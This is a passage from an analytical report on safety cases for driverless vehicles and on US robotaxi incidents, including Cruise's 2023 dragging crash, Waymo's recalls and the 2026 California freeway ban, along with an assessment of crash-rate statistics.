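- The context argument explains the system, its ODD and its terms to outsiders.
- The soundness argument explains why anyone should trust the rest.

For a fallback, it is useful to separate evidence about the product from evidence about the process. A manufacturer may follow every required procedure and still have a backup that takes 0.9 seconds to start steering. A successful track test is little evidence of whether the company will notice a faulty batch of backup computers next year. Loba and colleagues show that their structure can accommodate the usual arguments about automated driving, but they did not test whether reviewers find more mistakes with it. They also accept that structuring an argument always involves subjective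 choices.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, written by several of the same researchers, sets out when to do this work. It criticises the common habit of assembling the argument just before release, when a gap may require an expensive redesign. Its life cycle has three phases:

1. In baselining, engineers prepare a general template for the argument.
2. In evolution, they adapt it while designing the vehicle, by filling in details, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones.
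3. In continuous maintenance, they use evidence from the road to check and update it.

The researchers demonstrate this with the earlier example of a lorry leaving its ODD. The template lacked the last of the three claims, that the lorry then performs an MRM, so the researchers added it. Such a basic omission suggests a weakness in the template, which they would also correct for later projects. The example was deliberately small, so it doesn't show how well the method works on an argument with thousands of claims.

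### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case usually want to release the vehicle and start from the claim that it is safe, so they can easily look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* reports a related criticism by Hobbs and colleagues that engineers who collect evidence before working out the argument tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have. For example, a team with 10,000 successful runs on a dry track may never consider how the vehicle behaves on ice.

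The paper links this bias to severe accidents and cites the official review of the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The review found that people working on its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Independent review is one remedy, and Loba and colleagues include it in their soundness argument. They also recommend looking for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the taxi's track tests could be that the measuring cable kept the backup running. Engineers then have to disprove the defeater, change the design or weaken the claim. This works better than asking a reviewer whether the argument is convincing, because a fluent argument may seem so even when it is wrong.

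European authorities make spot checks to see whether the manufacturer's safety argument is logical and whether engineers have implemented it in the vehicle. Their assessors must know the standards on faults and functional insufficiencies. Spot checks can catch a careless manufacturer, but a missing claim is much harder to find than a badly supported one. It would help if manufacturers had to state before each test which result would make them withdraw the claim.

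UL 4600 uses measurements called safety performance indicators to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests measuring how often a lorry fails to detect heavy snow, and how many of its MRMs end in a minimal risk condition (MRC). The UN working group on automated driving has these indicators on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

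An overall success rate for MRMs can hide frequent failures in rare situations. Suppose one in 100 MRMs follows a computer failure in a bend. If the backup failed in 5 per cent of those cases, 50 times the permitted rate, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. The manufacturer therefore needs separate figures for each important fault and type of road. A success rate for MRMs also leaves out vehicles that should have started one but didn't, and it counts a stop just beyond the crest of a hill as a success.

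It can be just as hard to judge whether a stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad note that if a monitor makes the vehicle brake and the outcome is safe, that does not prove the braking was needed. Engineers have to use the recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the braking, which again raises the question of whether the simulation is credible.

When an indicator exceeds its limit, the life-cycle paper allows engineers to revise the argument or to recalibrate the assumptions and the limit itself. This is reasonable because early limits may well be wrong. But if a team raises the limit after every bad result, its confirmation bias now affects the indicators instead of the tests. Someone not responsible for the release date should have to approve such changes, with the old limit and the reason for the change on record.

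EU rules require manufacturers to notify authorities without delay of serious collisions while the ADS is driving. Manufacturers have a month to report that the ADS operated outside its ODD or failed to reach an MRC when necessary, if they need to remedy the problem. Each year, they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. Rare faults may occur too few times in a year to reveal a difference.

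Updates based on field data can correct a wrong assumption, but they also change the system that earlier tests examined. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying evidence over from the old version, some of which assume that the new version is an improvement. A team that has just fixed a fault will readily accept that assumption, even if the fix has slowed the backup's takeover from 0.6 seconds to 0.9. The team can repeat the software tests overnight and the hardware tests within days, but repeating a month of track tests after every update is unrealistic. The safety case should therefore specify which changes require the taxi to repeat the track tests at the bend.

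## What has happened when driverless vehicles reached their limits on public roads?

The cases below are all from the United States, and all but the first involve Waymo. Manufacturers there must report to NHTSA when they recall vehicles for a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, and the taxis often stay in service in the meantime.

| Case | Trigger | What the vehicle detected | Response | Harm | Correction |
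|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A human driver knocks a pedestrian into the taxi's path | A collision, which the ADS took for a side impact | Stops, then pulls over | The taxi drags the pedestrian | Software recall; Cruise loses its permits |
| School buses, 2025 | A bus stops with red lights flashing | The bus | Stops, then moves off too early | No collisions | Software update, now under federal review |
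| Power cut, December 2025 | Traffic signals go dark | The dark signals | Some taxis wait for remote staff | Blocked streets | Taxis receive information about outages |
| Flood, April 2026 | Water covers a fast road | Standing water | Slows, then drives in | Nobody on board | Tighter weather limits, updated maps |
| Roadworks, April and May 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Some taxis miss the closure or give priority to another hazard | Drives on at speed | Danger to road workers | Software recall |
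| Fireworks night, July 2026 | Gridlock | Unclear | Batteries run out in the road | Hours of obstruction | Unclear |
| Police directing traffic, 2026 | An officer signals by hand | The signal, until something hides the officer | Stops, then moves off | One collision | Software update |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Closure not properly recognised | Enters and drives on | No collisions | Waymo stops using freeways |

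### Stopping correctly, then moving too soon

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its ADS then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

The Cruise taxi could still steer and brake normally, but it pulled over because its software had wrongly assessed the crash. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but with a person under the car, any movement is worse than staying put. Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

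Tandon and colleagues list this case among their stopping incidents, although the dragging happened because the taxi moved again. They note that the full facts did not come out at first. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's taxis have twice made a milder version of the same mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a defect that could cause a taxi to drive past a stopped school bus instead of remaining stationary. Waymo traced the defect to software that it began releasing on 20 August 2025 and began replacing on 5 November. It reported no collisions and said the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as the taxi passed the bus.

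The update may not have been enough, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the update worked.

In the other case, a taxi followed the directions of a police officer at an intersection, but something then briefly hid the officer from view and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver remembers an instruction to wait after losing sight of the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating its taxis on 6 November 2026, two weeks before it filed the recall.

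A test that checked only whether the vehicle stopped would have passed all three designs. Rules on leaving an MRC would not have helped much in the cases of the bus and the police officer, because these were ordinary stops in traffic and the ADS had not detected a problem. Engineers therefore need to test how long a vehicle stays stopped, including when the reason for stopping disappears from view.

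### When many vehicles stop at once

Fleet-wide stoppages predate Waymo's current fleet. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023. They clustered in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and could not move out of the way. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

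A much larger test came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about 130,000 electricity customers in San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some taxis waited in the road. Tandon and colleagues report that human drivers had to swerve around the stationary vehicles.

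It is sensible for a taxi to ask for confirmation when one signal fails, but when hundreds fail together, the requests overload the remote staff, as in the earlier example of 70 operators. Waymo responded by giving its taxis information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This seems the right correction because it reduces the number of requests.

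On 4 July 2026, Waymo taxis were caught in the same traffic jam after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some apparently ran out of charge and could no longer move (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waymo employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to remove them. Two other taxis drove over small fireworks in the street and caught fire. One had a passenger, who got out unhurt.

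Trock's account relies on news reports and social media videos. It gives no number of stranded vehicles and no explanation from Waymo, so it is weaker evidence than a recall filing. It is still useful because an empty battery is one of the easiest failures to predict.

Suppose a taxi has 10 kilowatt-hours left. At 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, it can drive 50 kilometres, which seems ample for a trip across town, but if its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2.5 kilowatts, the same charge lasts only four hours in a jam. An operator that measures the reserve in kilometres may overlook this. Driving 500 metres to a side street would use 0.1 kilowatt-hours, about as much as standing still for two and a half minutes, so a taxi could set aside that energy long before the battery was empty. On a completely blocked street, however, it may not be able to reach a side street.

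New Californian rules let emergency officials tell an operator to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News adds that vehicles already inside the restricted zone must leave and no others may enter. This should keep working taxis away from a fire or a shooting, but a taxi with an empty battery cannot move, and one waiting for remote advice may need that advice before it can obey.

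### Driving on when the road is closed

Waymo's other recalls concern taxis that carried on when they should have stopped or gone another way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty taxi that came to an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). In its letter acknowledging the recall of 3,791 automated driving systems, NHTSA (2026) describes software that may let a taxi slow down and then drive into standing water. The taxi had detected a problem but did not stop for it. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which amounts to narrowing the ODD until the software is improved.

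Roadworks on freeways (motorways) have been a more persistent problem. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two problems. In Phoenix, one taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven taxis drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to the taxis failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

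Giving priority to other hazards is an understandable mistake. If a lorry drifts towards a taxi, an empty lane beside the taxi looks like a good escape route, even though it may be empty because people are working further along it.

According to the filing, the taxis could drive through such zones "at speed". Stopping from 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) at 4 m/s², for example, takes 122 metres and nearly 8 seconds. Workers who believe the lane is closed may not be watching for traffic.

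Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of incidents and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 automated driving systems. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards, and slow the taxi when it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it keeps taxis out of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

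The original filing of 17 June, also published by NHTSA, described the remedy only in general terms. The details above come from the amended version of 2 July. Neither version includes test results showing how much the remedy reduced the risk.

Experience on the road could not have shown this in nine days. The 13 entries happened on only three days in a 37-day period, or about one day in 12. Taxis that run the same software and meet the same closure do not make mistakes independently, so it is better to count days with an incident than vehicles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such days had become ten times rarer, Waymo would have needed about a year of freeway driving without an incident. This estimate is rough, and probably too long, because of the restrictions during those 37 days. Still, Waymo must have relied mainly on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

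### The ban and the national pause

The problem returned in the autumn. According to Rivers, the new recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three taxis entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

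The California DMV then intervened, citing two recent incidents as well as the longer history. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes both incidents. Three taxis entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, on 5 November according to Potter. If that date is right, and so is the 9 November date in the filing, the filing describes a separate event. The day after the Burlingame incident, a taxi tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it.

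The police were carrying out what Californians call a traffic break. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody overtakes, which gives crews time to remove debris or deal with a crash. There are no signs to instruct drivers. Hogan thinks the taxi would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but sees a danger in a vehicle driving on a road that workers or police believe is effectively closed.

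On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. The ban covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and believed the danger had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

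Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still serves ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed recalls over closed lanes and hand signals. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no software fix for closed lanes, so its taxis were staying off freeways. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the taxis can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

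Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", and they were very rare per ride. If its taxis were completing 400,000 rides a week, the figure Waymo reported early in 2026, they would have completed about 2.3 million in the 40 days to 9 November. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be about one per 200,000 rides, although many of those rides never used a freeway.

The word "isolated" fits less well, because Waymo made changes after the Phoenix incidents, again in June and again on 6 November, and each time further taxis then drove into closed lanes. This suggests that each change dealt with particular closures rather than with the general ability to recognise a closed road. Excluding freeways from the ODD was crude, but it removed the danger at once and left the rest of the service running.

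### What the crash rates show

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. Potter reports the company's claim that its driverless taxis have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Readers need to know the distance driven, the human drivers used for comparison and the statistical uncertainty to interpret these percentages.

Researchers at Waymo published all three for an earlier period. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving up to the end of January 2025. It uses crash data from federal reports and mileage from Waymo, and compares them with crash data for people driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

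The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer such collisions with a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common.

The interval matters more when crashes are few. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over a given distance and the taxis had one. The reduction is 95 per cent, but one crash is too few for a precise estimate. A standard calculation that treats the human figure as exact gives a range of about 72 to 99.9 per cent. Even a 72 per cent reduction would be a great improvement, so the general conclusion that the taxis crash less still holds.

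Deaths are too rare for the same test. Traffic in the United States causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total in the state from 2023 onwards at 61.5 million miles. At the national rate, one would expect less than one death over that distance. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a death rate is below the national average would take about 250 million miles without a death. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, which makes it a poor comparison for taxis in cities.

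The study is convincing about the driving it covers. Waymo employees wrote it, but outsiders can check the federal crash reports and the statistics on human drivers. It has less bearing on the freeway ban, because its data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Its low crash rate at city intersections does not show how the taxis behave when they approach a coned-off lane at 100 km/h.

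### Low crash rates and rare mistakes

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle certain rare events badly. Suppose a fleet has 72 injury crashes over 100 million miles, where human drivers would have 400. That is 82 per cent fewer. If it also enters closed lanes 20 times, and one in ten of those entries causes an injury crash, the total rises to 74 and the reduction falls to 81.5 per cent. Nobody would notice that change in the overall figures, even though the fleet might be far worse than a careful driver at avoiding closed lanes.

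The two findings are useful for different questions. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should care most about their overall effect on injuries, including the injuries they prevent. A road worker behind a row of cones has good reason to ask how often robotaxis drive through the cones, because more safe miles elsewhere would not protect that worker.

Restricting a safer-than-average fleet can cause injuries, because some passengers will switch to human drivers and some of those drivers will crash. This would be a strong argument against the freeway ban if driverless taxis were also known to be safer on freeways. Human drivers crash less per mile there than on city streets, so the taxis have less room to improve on them. No one has published a good comparison for freeways, so neither California nor Waymo can show whether the ban causes or prevents more injuries overall. But the DMV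 had evidence of a specific danger that remained after several corrections, and its ban did not apply to the city service.

Crash rates leave out some of the harm. A taxi that delays an ambulance may make an injury worse without being involved in a crash. The cars that stopped in North Beach and the cars with empty batteries caused hours of disruption, but this would not raise an injury rate. It may even lower the rate, because stationary cars don't hit people.

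### What the public record leaves out

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, the main federal source on such events, requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash as the order intends, telling NHTSA the same day and filing the required report five days later, according to the agency. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating, partly because a careful driver might have been going more slowly with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby.

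If the child had stepped back soon enough, there would have been no crash to report. Most stops in traffic lanes, requests to remote staff, and near misses with road workers also go uncounted under the order. The UN rules have a similar gap for stops in unsafe places.

Recall filings cover some of these events, but only after a company decides there is a defect. Even then, the count may be incomplete. Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries into construction zones, but the company considered "these and other events", and the filing doesn't describe the others.

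Successes are even harder to find. If a taxi's main steering motor fails and the taxi uses the backup to stop in a lay-by, there is no crash to report, and a single broken motor does not normally lead to a recall. Such stops may happen every week or hardly ever, so the public record is a poor guide to how well redundancy works. All eight cases in the table began with something outside the vehicle rather than a broken part.

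California's 2026 rules require broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. The summary of fallback stops by location suggested earlier would be more useful if it also gave the cause and duration of each stop. The fireworks night would then be recorded as a number of blocked vehicle-hours, and a steering failure that ended in a lay-by without incident would count as a success.
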